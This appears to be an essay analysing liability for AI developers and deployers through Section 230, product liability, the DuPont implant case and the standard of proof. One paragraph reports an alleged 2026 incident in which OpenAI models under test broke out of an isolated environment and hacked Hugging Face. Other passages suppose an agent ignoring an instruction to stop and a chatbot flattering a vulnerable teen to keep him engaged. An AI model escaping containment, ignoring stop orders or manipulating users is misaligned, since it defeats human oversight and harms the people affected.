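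Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court ruled in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be sued as the publisher of an anonymous user's post because it moderated its message boards. That ruling gave services a reason to stop moderating. Courts have since stressed that a host cannot screen millions of strangers' posts, and that if every complaint exposed it to a lawsuit, it would delete many lawful posts to be safe.

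Under copyright law's notice-and-takedown safe harbor, a host owes no damages for infringing files that users store if it meets certain conditions, including promptly removing the files after the owner notifies it. Section 230, by contrast, generally protects a host even if it knowingly leaves a libel online.

### What investors and websites did when the rules changed

The best measurements come from a copyright ruling rather than from Section 230. In *Lost in the Clouds*, Lerner and Rafert (2015) studied venture capital investment in cloud computing companies, which store and process customers' data on remote servers. The ruling concerned Cablevision, a cable television company that had planned a video recorder that would keep recordings on the company's servers instead of in the customer's home. A trial court decided in 2007 that this infringed copyright. An appeals court reversed the decision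 in 2008, partly because it considered that the customer who pressed "record", rather than Cablevision, made the copy.

Investors had reason to care about liability because record companies had earlier sued the investors behind the music-sharing service Napster, and those investors settled for an estimated nine-figure sum. After the Cablevision ruling, share prices of 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose by 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected over two days.

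Lerner and Rafert's main analysis is a difference-in-differences comparison of the United States with the European Union, where the ruling had no force, from 2006 to 2010. Cloud companies' share of venture investment in information technology rose by about 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in Europe. Lerner and Rafert estimate the extra American investment at between $728 million and about $1.3 billion over two and a half years.

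Several checks support the direction of the result. Investment in American internet companies in general did not rise relative to investment in European ones. The effect was clear for companies that store customers' files, which the ruling helped most, but statistically insignificant for companies that sell ready-made software. Cloud companies in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding, gained more than those elsewhere in the country.

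The size of the effect is much less certain. Investment in American cloud companies rose by $53.7 million a quarter, or $537 million over the ten quarters after the ruling. All of Lerner and Rafert's dollar estimates are higher than that, so they imply that investment would have fallen without the ruling. It might have, since a financial crisis was under way. But the estimates rely on Europe as a guide to what would have happened, and European cloud companies had been receiving only about $7 million a quarter.

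The study also reports that a French ruling against an online video recorder reduced investment in French cloud companies. Those companies had received no venture capital in the three years before the ruling, so the reduction means that investment in them didn't keep up with investment in the rest of the EU. A trade association for computer and communications companies helped fund the research, which came out as a working paper without peer review.

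Lerner and Rafert measured investment but not harm. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether society gained overall, because film studios and other copyright owners may have invested less. They also can't separate the effect of a favorable rule from the effect of a clear one. A law that made AI developers liable for some outputs, but specified exactly which ones, might also reassure investors. The study gives a16z some support on startups, since it suggests that a legal threat can keep venture capital away from young companies. It is weaker evidence about the largest developers, which have far more money to defend themselves.

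There is less evidence on what happens when immunity is narrowed. In 2018 Congress removed Section 230's protection for some claims about sex trafficking. Within days of the vote, Craigslist closed its American personal ads, many of which were ordinary dating ads. Its decision shows that a service may drop a whole category of content to avoid the risk from part of it, though not whether trafficking fell. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once. It also found that platforms had moved abroad, which made evidence harder to gather. The law's effects are hard to separate from those of the closure of Backpage, a leading site for sex ads, which federal authorities seized a few days before the president signed the law.

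### How a model's answer differs from a stranger's post

The argument that social networks carry too many posts to review in advance partly applies to AI developers, who can't read millions of answers in advance either. But a developer has much more control over those answers than a social network has over its users' posts, because it trains the model that writes them and can retrain it or add filters.

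Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much difference that control makes. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, users of the social network X could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit someone's photo, and the result would appear as a public reply. xAI opened image generation to all X users in December 2025. Lawyers for people who appeared in the images say that Grok then produced hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit pictures of women and minors. xAI restricted the feature on January 8, whereas if strangers had made those pictures with their own software, X would have had to find and remove them one at a time.

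Someone libeled in a post on a website can sue the person who wrote it, though that person may be hard to find. When a model answers a neutral question by falsely accusing someone of a crime, no other person wrote the accusation, so immunity for the developer could leave the victim with no one to sue. That would go further than Congress did in 1996, when Section 230 protected websites but left posters liable. The experience of websites is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a shield that would leave no one liable.

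Agents' actions are even further from Section 230's original purpose. The law applies to claims that treat a service as a publisher or speaker, and the customer who lost a place in an Australian fitness class would be complaining about a break-in rather than published content. If an agent instead posted a false accusation on a review site, the site would probably be immune because the accusation came from someone else. The developer, the deployer and the user would then have to argue over which of them was the source of the accusation.

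A company doesn't lose immunity merely by using AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which a federal court in California held that Section 230 protected X from claims over a suspended account. The user alleged that an AI system had picked the account for suspension. The system was helping X decide which users' posts to carry, and Section 230 already protected that decision when employees made it.

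### The case for partial immunity

Some outputs come almost entirely from the user. If a man dictates a false accusation against his neighbor and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the model adds nothing that makes the accusation libelous. The developer is in a similar position to Roommates.com with its comment box and has a good argument for immunity.

Grok's images are harder to fit into that argument. The plaintiffs say that users typed instructions such as "Remove her clothes", so the user supplied both the photo and the idea. But Grok made the nude image, which is the harmful part. A developer might cite the Cablevision ruling to argue that whoever presses the button makes the copy. The comparison is limited, because Cablevision's recorder reproduced an existing program exactly, while Grok produced a new picture.

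De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, mention that Section 230 might apply to models because their training data includes information that third parties put online. They note as a counterargument that hallucinations, which are confident and plausible but false outputs, come from the model's own programming and training. They don't settle the legal question.

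Immunity could depend on how closely a chatbot's answer follows its source. A chatbot that accurately quotes a named web page does roughly what a search engine does and could have similar protection, while one that invents a court case could have none. Many answers fall in between, such as a summary of a news story that leaves out the word "allegedly". A court would have to compare the answer with its source before it could rule on immunity. That takes time and money, and much of Section 230's value to websites is that it gets weak cases dismissed early.

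The worry that liability causes excessive caution applies to AI developers too. A host earns very little from any single post, and a developer earns very little from any single answer, so both have a strong incentive to avoid anything that might bring a lawsuit. If a developer had to pay for every mistake, it might train its model to refuse questions about politicians' criminal records or the safe dose of a medicine, and users would lose many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

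Lawmakers could respond with a version of notice-and-takedown, in which a developer would become liable only if its model repeated a false claim after the victim had reported it. This would work less well than it does for copyright, because removing one false claim from a model is harder than deleting a hosted file. A filter that blocks a person's name would also block true statements about that person and anyone who shares the name. Nor would the rule help with harms that happen once, such as when someone immediately follows a dangerous instruction.

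### What courts have decided so far

The best-known American ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters. According to *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the company argued that its chatbot could not be subject to strict product liability because software is not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected the company's motion to dismiss. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, she treated the app as a product so long as the defect arose from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

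That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a design choice, but much harder to apply to the conversation itself. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users talking, and the model therefore flatters a depressed teenager and discourages him from logging off. The flattery is expression, but it results from the training, which is design. Under Sharkey's view that choices about training data can be evidence of a defective design, product liability would cover this case, but a court that concentrated on the words might exclude it.

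The company also argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. Judge Anne Conway said that "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that she still let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Free-speech advocates objected to her ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory" and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

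FIRE has a reasonable point, because users read chatbot answers for the same reasons they read books. But a ruling that the output is speech would not give developers full immunity, since libel is also speech and courts award damages for it. The ruling would matter most in cases where a plaintiff claims that words that were neither false nor threatening led a vulnerable person to self-harm.

*Garcia* will not resolve these questions. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the litigation, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle to settle several similar suits. The May 2025 order therefore remains one trial judge's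 early view, and it did not decide whether Section 230 covers a chatbot. No jury considered whether the chatbot caused the death.

Plaintiffs are making the same argument about design against social networks, even though Section 230 clearly protects the hosting of users' posts. In February 2026 a California state judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims that TikTok's features are addictive and harm children (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). If a company can be liable for the design of a feed of other people's videos, AI developers will find it hard to argue that Section 230 protects the design of a chatbot that writes its own material.

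*St. Clair v. xAI* raises the Section 230 question more directly. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political commentator, sued xAI in January 2026, alleging that Grok made sexually explicit images of her at users' requests, including one based on a photo of her at 14. Her claims include defective design and negligence (MLex, *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). She argues in her complaint that Section 230 does not apply because Grok's material is "xAI's own creation" (The Verge, 2026).

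So far the parties have fought over where the case should be heard. xAI sued St. Clair in Texas for $75,000, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute there (Delouya, *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, 2026). In July a New York judge refused to pause the transfer of her own suit to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). On October 20 a Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit against her (Clough, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*, 2026). Neither decision concerned Section 230.

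A proposed class action in California may reach that question sooner. *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026) reports that a federal judge declined on September 28 to pause the case or move it to Texas. KQED describes one plaintiff who is not alleged to use X. She alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor, and nobody shared those images on X. Her claim therefore does not concern hosting, and xAI would have to argue that Section 230 covers making an image. A company's terms of service are also a weaker defense against someone who never had an account.

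Developers can win without immunity, as OpenAI did in a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI. It considered ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the journalist's disbelief of the claim, and found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed. A victim whose employer believed a similar answer would have a stronger case. Still, the ruling is evidence against the idea that, without Section 230, developers would face ruinous liability for every false sentence.

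### What immunity would do to accuracy

No one has measured how a legal shield would affect the accuracy of AI models, so the closest work is theoretical. De Chiara and colleagues compare the outcomes when the developer is liable for hallucinations and when the professional using the model is liable.

In their model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one. The risky treatment harms the patient with probability q, causing a loss of H. The doctor asks an AI system for advice. With probability ρ the system is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise it is hallucinating and its advice is random, so it recommends the risky treatment half the time, even when that treatment would cause harm. If the doctor follows the advice without checking it, the probability of harm is q(1 − ρ)/2.

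A liable developer expects to pay that probability times H. Each unit of extra reliability saves it qH/2, so it keeps improving the system until the cost of the next improvement, c′, reaches the same amount:

c′ = qH/2.

If the doctor checks the advice and catches a hallucination with probability m, extra reliability saves the developer (1 − m)qH/2. With q = 0.3, H = 20 and m = 0.8, that saving is 0.6, compared with 3 when the doctor doesn't check. Better checking by users can therefore make developers invest less in reliability. If the law shields the developer completely, extra reliability saves it nothing, so it doesn't invest at all.

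This last result assumes that buyers can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, and so won't pay more for it. If they could see that investment, making the doctor liable would lead to the ideal outcome, because doctors would pay more for an accurate system to avoid being sued. Reliable public testing could thus replace some of the incentive that developer liability provides. De Chiara and colleagues also leave out the developer's reputation. The makers of medical scanners improved their machines without being liable, so the prediction of zero investment is probably too pessimistic.

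Making the doctor liable also gives the doctor the right incentive to check. A doctor who can make the developer pay may not check. De Chiara and colleagues find that, for high-risk activities, liability for the professional can be the better rule only when it leads to worthwhile checking, which requires a moderately accurate system. Once the system is so accurate that checking is a waste of effort, developer liability is better. If nobody is liable, users are careless and developers don't invest, which combines the worst features of the other two rules.

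Section 230 would be a poor model for AI in that last situation. If it protected developers but doctors stayed liable, doctors would still have a legal reason to do some checking. Extending it to chatbots that talk directly to the public would often leave nobody with such a reason, because no professional stands between the model and a 14-year-old using it at home.

Some developers already accept liability by contract. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers if copyright owners sue them over material its AI software generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to investing more in avoiding infringement. The promise is also modest evidence against a severe chilling effect, since Microsoft took on the cost voluntarily. But it covers only copyright claims against Microsoft's customers, so it doesn't help a stranger defamed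 by the software's output.

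## Is a model developer more like a parts supplier or a manufacturer?

When a product built on another company's model injures someone, the developer can argue that it only supplied a part, like the motor in Andrew Ng's blender. The failure of a jaw implant in the late 1980s provides the main evidence on what happens when people sue a supplier, and some of the best evidence that liability can slow innovation.

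### How patients came to sue DuPont

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the temporomandibular joint, which connects the jaw to the skull. Its implant won FDA approval in 1983 and quickly became the standard choice of oral surgeons. Several years later, surgeons noticed that implants were breaking apart and that patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons not to implant any more, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits.

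Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and, unlike Vitek, had plenty of money. Galasso and Luo report 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses in more than 40 states. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

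DuPont had good reason to expect protection. Under the component-parts doctrine, the supplier of a part or raw material is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product. It can be liable if the part itself was defective, or if it helped integrate the part into the product and that integration caused the harm. The doctrine exists partly because a company whose material goes into thousands of products has no special knowledge of each one and can't foresee its dangers, and partly because the buyer may alter the material substantially. Since the 1950s DuPont had also told device makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that the device makers must rely on their own medical judgment. Its record at trial suggests that these protections held up in court, but the cases were still slow and expensive.

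In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers that it would phase out sales of materials for permanent implants within about a year. Makers of temporary implants could still buy materials under contracts with specific terms for managing risk. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped supplying permanent implants in 1992, amid similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Companies that made pacemakers and heart valves had to stockpile materials or look for new sources, even though they had nothing to do with jaw implants.

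### What happened to implant research

Galasso and Luo used this episode for a difference-in-differences study of 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They compared patent categories that mostly covered implants with other device categories, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They excluded jaw and breast implants, where research could have dropped simply because the products had failed.

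After 1990, non-implant categories averaged 2.06 patents a year. Implant categories had averaged 0.52 fewer than the others before 1990, so their expected average without the lawsuits was 1.54. Their actual average was 0.56 lower than that, a shortfall of 36%.

The 36% figure comes from a 2019 version of the study. In the abstract of the article published in 2022, Galasso and Luo call the effect "large and negative", and most of the checks in the online appendix show a similar drop in the number of patents. But two models there that estimate proportional changes imply smaller drops of about 14% and 27%, and the 14% estimate is only marginally significant. The lawsuits very probably reduced implant research, but 36% may be on the high side.

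Patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued could also explain a drop in implant patenting. To test this, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign companies that sold implants in the United States. The foreign companies faced the same nervous patients and the same liability law, but had easier access to suppliers outside the country. American companies' implant patenting fell relative to that of the foreign companies, which suggests that the loss of suppliers caused much of the drop. The gap widened through 1995 as more suppliers left. Polymer makers' own patenting did not fall, even at DuPont.

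Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They do not subtract the cost of any injuries those devices would have caused, so the figure isn't an estimate of the net loss to society.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. According to Galasso and Luo, the act exempts suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they do not take part in designing, producing, testing or distributing the implants. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. The timing is consistent with the act having helped, but Galasso and Luo do not claim to have measured its effect precisely.

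### Why a supplier leaves

Their explanation for the withdrawal is a short model. A supplier sells the same material in a risky market and in a much larger safe one. In the risky market, the most that buyers would pay, after their own development costs, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price of p, a share 1 − p of them buy. Each sale there also brings the supplier an expected liability cost of l, so it chooses p to maximize

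(p − l)(1 − p),

which gives

p = (1 + l)/2.

With no liability, the price is 0.5 and half the potential buyers develop a product. If liability (l) is 0.4, the price rises to 0.7 and the share who develop a product falls to 30%, so research in the risky market falls by 40%. Once l reaches 1, the supplier leaves the market because it would have to charge more than any buyer would pay.

A supplier decides whether to sell for a particular use by comparing the liability from that use with what customers for it will pay, regardless of the supplier's total income. DuPont was rich, but almost none of its revenue came from implants, so it lost little revenue by leaving. Its wealth may even have encouraged it to leave, because plaintiffs with weak cases prefer defendants who can pay large awards.

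Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI. They expect large suppliers of general-purpose inputs to withdraw from risky fields when harms are hard to predict and when many customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if they faced a large claim. Both conditions hold in much of the market for products built on frontier models.

### Developers that sell access

A frontier developer can't abandon AI, its main business, but it can stop supplying models for a particular use, as DuPont stopped supplying materials for implants. Suppose a startup pays $20,000 a year for access to a model and builds a tool that tells patients how urgently they need a doctor. One wrong answer could bring a claim for millions of dollars, and the developer would lose little revenue by turning the startup away. So even a developer with high total revenue could repeat what DuPont did. It would probably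 cut off access in risky fields with many small deployers and keep supplying its largest customers.

But l is fixed in Galasso and Luo's model, whereas an AI developer can change it. DuPont's only practical way to make Vitek's implant safer was to refuse to sell. The developer of a closed model can retrain or filter it, watch for dangerous patterns of use, and cut off a single customer. It can also charge more for a risky use, which DuPont would have found hard because device makers could buy ordinary polymers from wholesalers. Liability gives the developer a reason to take these steps, and some of them will cost less than giving up the revenue. In later work, Galasso and Luo suggest that the DuPont case shows the harm from misallocating liability within a supply chain. Liability for a party that can reduce the risk is a different policy, and the implant study provides little evidence against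 it.

The best argument for treating a model developer as a parts supplier appears in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which points out that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but do not know how people will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, although they are often smaller and less technically capable. This is close to the reasoning behind the component-parts doctrine. The argument is stronger for a developer that delivers a model and never sees it again than for one that keeps control by processing every request on its own servers.

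The doctrine would not protect a developer from every claim, since a part can itself be defective. The maker of a blender's motor is responsible if the motor catches fire, but not if the blender has no lid. If a deployer gives an agent unlimited access to a company's payroll and the agent pays a false invoice, the deployer's design is the more obvious problem. If the agent ignores a clear instruction to stop, the fault is more likely in the model, and other products built on that model may share it. Many cases will involve both kinds of fault, such as when a model is somewhat prone to accepting false invoices and the deployer knew that but skipped a human check.

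European law gives suppliers less protection. The EU's 1985 product liability directive already counted makers of parts and raw materials as producers (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, 2022). The revised directive extends strict liability to makers of defective components and software, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). This appears to conflict with Dean Ball's remark that Europe's software liability rules exclude AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes dividing an AI system into layers, from the computers to the records of what the system did, and holding whoever controls a layer liable for its failures. Under this proposal, a contract naming the deployer as owner of the whole system would not by itself make the deployer responsible for layers it can't control.

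This approach fits the DuPont evidence well. DuPont controlled only the quality of its polymer, so it would have been liable for a bad batch of polymer but not for a bad implant design. Similarly, a developer would be liable for how it trained the model, and a deployer for what it connected the model to. The approach is harder to apply when the model and the systems connected to it interact, because a court has to decide which one failed.

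Sometimes the developer is also the deployer. At least eight American states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT and sells the finished service, so in those cases it resembles Vitek more than DuPont.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident that July, before any sale, in which OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. No court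 has ruled on the allegations, and California's claims rest on public nuisance and unfair business practices rather than product liability. Whatever the merits of those claims, a developer that was running its own models can't blame a customer's integration.

A developer's ability to monitor use can also lead to lawsuits. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity by the shooter on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). DuPont could not have faced a similar claim because it could not see what happened in an operating room. If courts considered only what developers knew, developers would have a reason not to look, as Ramakrishnan fears with safety testing. A standard based on what developers could reasonably have monitored would avoid rewarding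 them for not looking.

### Developers that give their models away

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It may earn nothing from most users, and it can't monitor them or recall the model. Open-weight developers resemble DuPont more than companies that sell access do, and could be more affected by liability in some ways.

If the model is free, the price in Galasso and Luo's formula is zero and the developer can't raise it to cover a risk. Any expected liability then makes releasing the model a loss, unless the developer benefits in another way, such as by selling related services or attracting researchers. A large technology company that gives away a model as a sideline would be in almost exactly DuPont's position, because its large revenues elsewhere would attract plaintiffs and it would lose little direct revenue by stopping.

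DuPont could stop selling to implant makers while still selling to carmakers. An open-weight developer can forbid a use in its license, but it can't see or stop most violations. If one use creates too much liability, the developer's only sure protection is not to release the next model. Schools, laboratories and small businesses with harmless uses would then go without it too, so the effect on innovation could be broader than in the implant study.

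The comparison with DuPont is weaker before release, when the developer decides what to train its model to do, can test it for dangerous abilities, and can keep it private if the results are bad. A law could therefore hold an open-weight developer responsible for careless testing or a reckless release, but protect it from claims over what others later did to the model. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards is much like a buyer altering a raw material. The developer has a weaker defense, though, if it knew that anyone could remove the safeguards in an afternoon.

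The Biomaterials Act offers a rough model for such a law, since it protected suppliers only if they took no part in designing or selling the implant. A developer that publishes its weights and has no role in what others build could meet a similar condition, but one that hosts the model and helps customers adapt it probably could not.

However, the act left patients with someone else to sue. Implant makers are established companies that need the FDA's permission to sell. The person running an open model may be anonymous or have no money, so shielding the developer from liability could leave a victim without compensation. This happened to some extent in the original case, where DuPont won and the company most responsible for the jaw implants was bankrupt.

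Open models might also reduce the effect of liability on everyone else. Foreign implant makers suffered less because they could buy from foreign suppliers. If developers that sell access withdrew from medical advice, deployers could switch to an open model or a foreign one. That would save some products but move a risky use from models that a developer monitors to models that nobody monitors.

### Would liability for deployers create demand for safer models?

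The liability that a technology's users face can also affect research. Some American states cap the noneconomic damages, such as those for pain and suffering, that doctors may owe for malpractice. Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* found that these caps were associated with an average 15% reduction in medical device patenting in data from 1985 to 2005.

The proposed explanation is that doctors who worry about lawsuits will pay for equipment that prevents mistakes, such as patient monitors and better diagnostic tools. A cap on damages makes them worry less and buy less of this equipment, so inventors have less reason to develop it. Consistent with this, patenting fell most in the fields where malpractice claims were most likely. The caps did not affect patents of the highest or lowest quality, so the lost inventions were mostly of middling importance.

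Inventors in the states that passed the caps accounted for most of the effect, which is somewhat surprising because device makers can sell across the country. Inventors may work closely with nearby doctors and respond to what those doctors want. AI developers sell everywhere at once, so one state's rules for deployers might have less influence on them.

The study gives lawmakers another reason to keep some liability on deployers even if they also hold developers liable. A bank that has to pay when its AI agent empties the wrong account will want a model that makes fewer errors and software that limits what the agent can do. Other companies could sell it that software. Judging by the malpractice results, this demand would mostly produce useful, ordinary tools rather than breakthroughs in making models safe.

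Deployers can demand safety only if they can recognize it, as De Chiara and colleagues' model of hallucinations also implies. Doctors can judge whether a monitor gives useful warnings because they know medicine. But a small business that buys access to an AI model may know nothing about how the model commonly fails.

Deployers may end up with much of the liability, however the law is meant to divide it. *Explainability matters* (2025) notes that an injured patient may sue the doctor even if an AI system caused the injury, because proving a defect in the system is too difficult. That could increase demand for models that keep clear records, since a doctor who has paid damages would need evidence to recover the money from the developer.

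But *Explainability matters* also observes that following the system's recommendation seems legally safer for a doctor. A doctor who follows bad advice can blame the system, while one who overrides good advice cannot. If courts accept that defense, liability will lead doctors to buy systems that are easy to defend in court, and to defer to them even when their own judgment is better. The incentive to buy safer systems depends on courts asking whether it was reasonable to rely on the advice.

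Shifting liability from deployers to developers in a single state could backfire. Galasso and Luo cite a 2018 study by Helland and colleagues, who argue that when a producer must charge the same price everywhere, making it more liable in one small jurisdiction can increase sales of a harmful product there. The price barely changes because most customers live elsewhere, while local professionals face less liability for using the product. Helland and colleagues tested the idea on drugs and doctors' prescriptions. If a small state made AI developers liable in place of its hospitals, developers might not raise their prices there, and hospitals might use the models less carefully.

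### What developers can settle by contract

Developers and deployers can use contracts to divide liability differently than a court would. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that software companies routinely offer their products "as is" and disclaim all liability in their terms of service. Makers of physical products did the same until courts stopped enforcing those disclaimers as strict liability expanded. Ball expects the protection for software to weaken and doubts that it should last for AI.

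A contract can cap the seller's liability instead of disclaiming it completely. Suppose a deployer pays $50,000 a year for a model under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. The deployer's agent then causes a stranger to lose $2 million. If the stranger sues the deployer and wins, the deployer can recover at most $50,000 from the developer, even if the model was the main cause of the loss. The developer then bears about 2.5% of the loss, so it has little financial reason to prevent the next accident. The cap does not bind the stranger, who could sue the developer directly, but the contract might also contain an indemnity requiring the deployer to reimburse the developer for any such claim.

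Ball wants to rely far more on contracts, but they would be supervised and would not simply disclaim liability. He imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each customer based on that customer's estimated risk. A developer might promise to cover millions of dollars in losses for a florist automating routine tasks, while a hospital would get less protection. Lawmakers could set minimum standards for these contracts, as they do for insurance policies, and developers would have to publish information about their models' reliability. In return, participating developers would be shielded from tort claims.

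This is a strong proposal for harm to the deployer itself. The florist would know in advance what the developer would pay and wouldn't need years of litigation to collect it. The developer would have a reason to make its model safer, because it could then offer better terms at lower cost. Cloud computing companies already promise to cover some losses from low-risk uses.

The main objection, made in a reader's reply below Ball's essay, is that most of the dispute over AI liability concerns people who never signed a contract, such as the customer who lost his place in the Australian fitness class. These bystanders can't negotiate, and what a developer would offer them depends on what they could win in court without a contract. If the law gave them nothing, neither the developer nor the deployer would gain by including them in a contract. The reader adds that the developer could reduce the risk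 much more easily than the victim.

Ball does ask who should pay when an AI error that no user could have foreseen hurts a bystander, and his contracts could include compensation for such people. But if developers are shielded from tort claims, that compensation will be only as good as the law requires. Lawmakers would have to decide how much a bystander should receive, for what kinds of harm, and from whom, all of which tort law determines now. Contracts could make payment faster and cheaper, which matters because much of the money in product lawsuits goes to legal expenses, but they would still need a rule for bystanders. Ball also says that his system probably would not cover catastrophes on its own.

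The implant industry offers some evidence on whether suppliers and customers can solve the problem by contract. Many of the suppliers that stayed in the market required device makers to indemnify them and to prove that they had enough insurance and other assets to do so. Most suppliers in the industry survey preferred to leave. Galasso and Luo suggest that negotiating with many small customers cost too much relative to the profit, and that the two sides could not agree on how risky the business had become. Ball's automated negotiators could solve the problem of negotiating costs, but they would not resolve the disagreement about risk unless someone could produce a credible estimate of it, and Ball says that nobody has a good quantitative model of the catastrophic risks.

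An indemnity also protects against losses only to the extent that the company that gave it can pay. If Vitek had promised to cover DuPont's losses, the promise would have become nearly worthless in June 1990, just as patients turned to DuPont. Galasso and Luo cite a 2005 theoretical paper by Hay and Spier, which shows that when a product's user harms a third party and can't pay the full damages, making the manufacturer pay the rest can be best under certain conditions. It may be better to hold only users liable when they differ a lot or know things about their own risk that the manufacturer doesn't.

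Applied to AI, the first rule would make a deployer pay as much as it could and the developer pay the rest. Developers would then have a reason to ask what their customers planned to build and whether they had insurance, as the remaining polymer suppliers did. This would mainly hurt small deployers, some of which would lose access because they couldn't afford the coverage. The case for the second rule is stronger for open-weight developers, which can't observe what customers do with their models, than for developers that handle every request themselves.

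## Can liability work when AI harm is spread thin or hard to trace?

Dividing liability between a developer and a deployer matters only if the injured person can prove that one of them caused the harm. A family may have every message a chatbot sent to their son and still be unable to show that he would have lived without the chatbot. A company may know that someone broke into its computers but not whose AI agent did it.

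### How the standard of proof changes incentives

In an American civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, which means a probability above 50%. A plaintiff can recover full damages at 51% but nothing at 49%.

Suppose an injury affects 10 in every 100,000 people a year, but 15 in every 100,000 who use a certain product. The product causes five of the 15 cases, or a third. If nothing distinguishes those five people from the other ten, each has a one-in-three chance of having been injured by the product, so all 15 lose in court. If the product instead raises the rate to 25, it causes 60% of the cases. All 25 people may then win, including the ten who would have been injured anyway.

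If R₀ is the rate without the product and R₁ is the rate with it, the probability that the product caused any one case is

(R₁ − R₀)/R₁.

This is above half only if the product more than doubles the rate.

Under proportional liability, the manufacturer would pay each injured person the full damages multiplied by this probability. The table assumes 100,000 users and damages of $1 million per injury.

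| Injuries among users | Injuries the product caused | Share caused | Manufacturer pays under the ordinary rule | Manufacturer pays under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 33% | $0 | $5 million |
| 19 | 9 | 47% | $0 | $9 million |
| 25 | 15 | 60% | $25 million | $15 million |

Proportional liability makes the manufacturer pay for exactly the harm it causes. Under the ordinary rule, a manufacturer saves $25 million by reducing injuries from 25 to 19 but nothing by reducing them further, so it has no legal reason to go below 19.

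A product with many users can do a lot of harm without doubling anyone's risk. ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly American users in August 2025, according to an OpenAI figure cited in a petition that users' lawyers filed with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). If a chatbot raised the yearly rate of some injury among that many people from 10 to 11 per 100,000, it would cause about 677 more injuries a year. But the chance that the chatbot caused any given user's injury would be only 9%, so under the ordinary rule the developer would owe nothing.

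Under proportional liability, the people a product injured receive only part of their losses, and others receive money for injuries it did not cause. Proportional liability also replaces a few large claims with many small ones, which would add to legal expenses.

Courts would also need good estimates of both rates. People who confide in a chatbot late at night may already have been lonelier than other people, so researchers who simply compare the two groups could blame the chatbot for problems that came before it. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time researchers finish the study.

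### How courts handled DES and asbestos

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules for plaintiffs who could not tell which defendant had injured them. In *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward the plaintiff at about the same time, and one pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show who had fired it, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he had not fired it.

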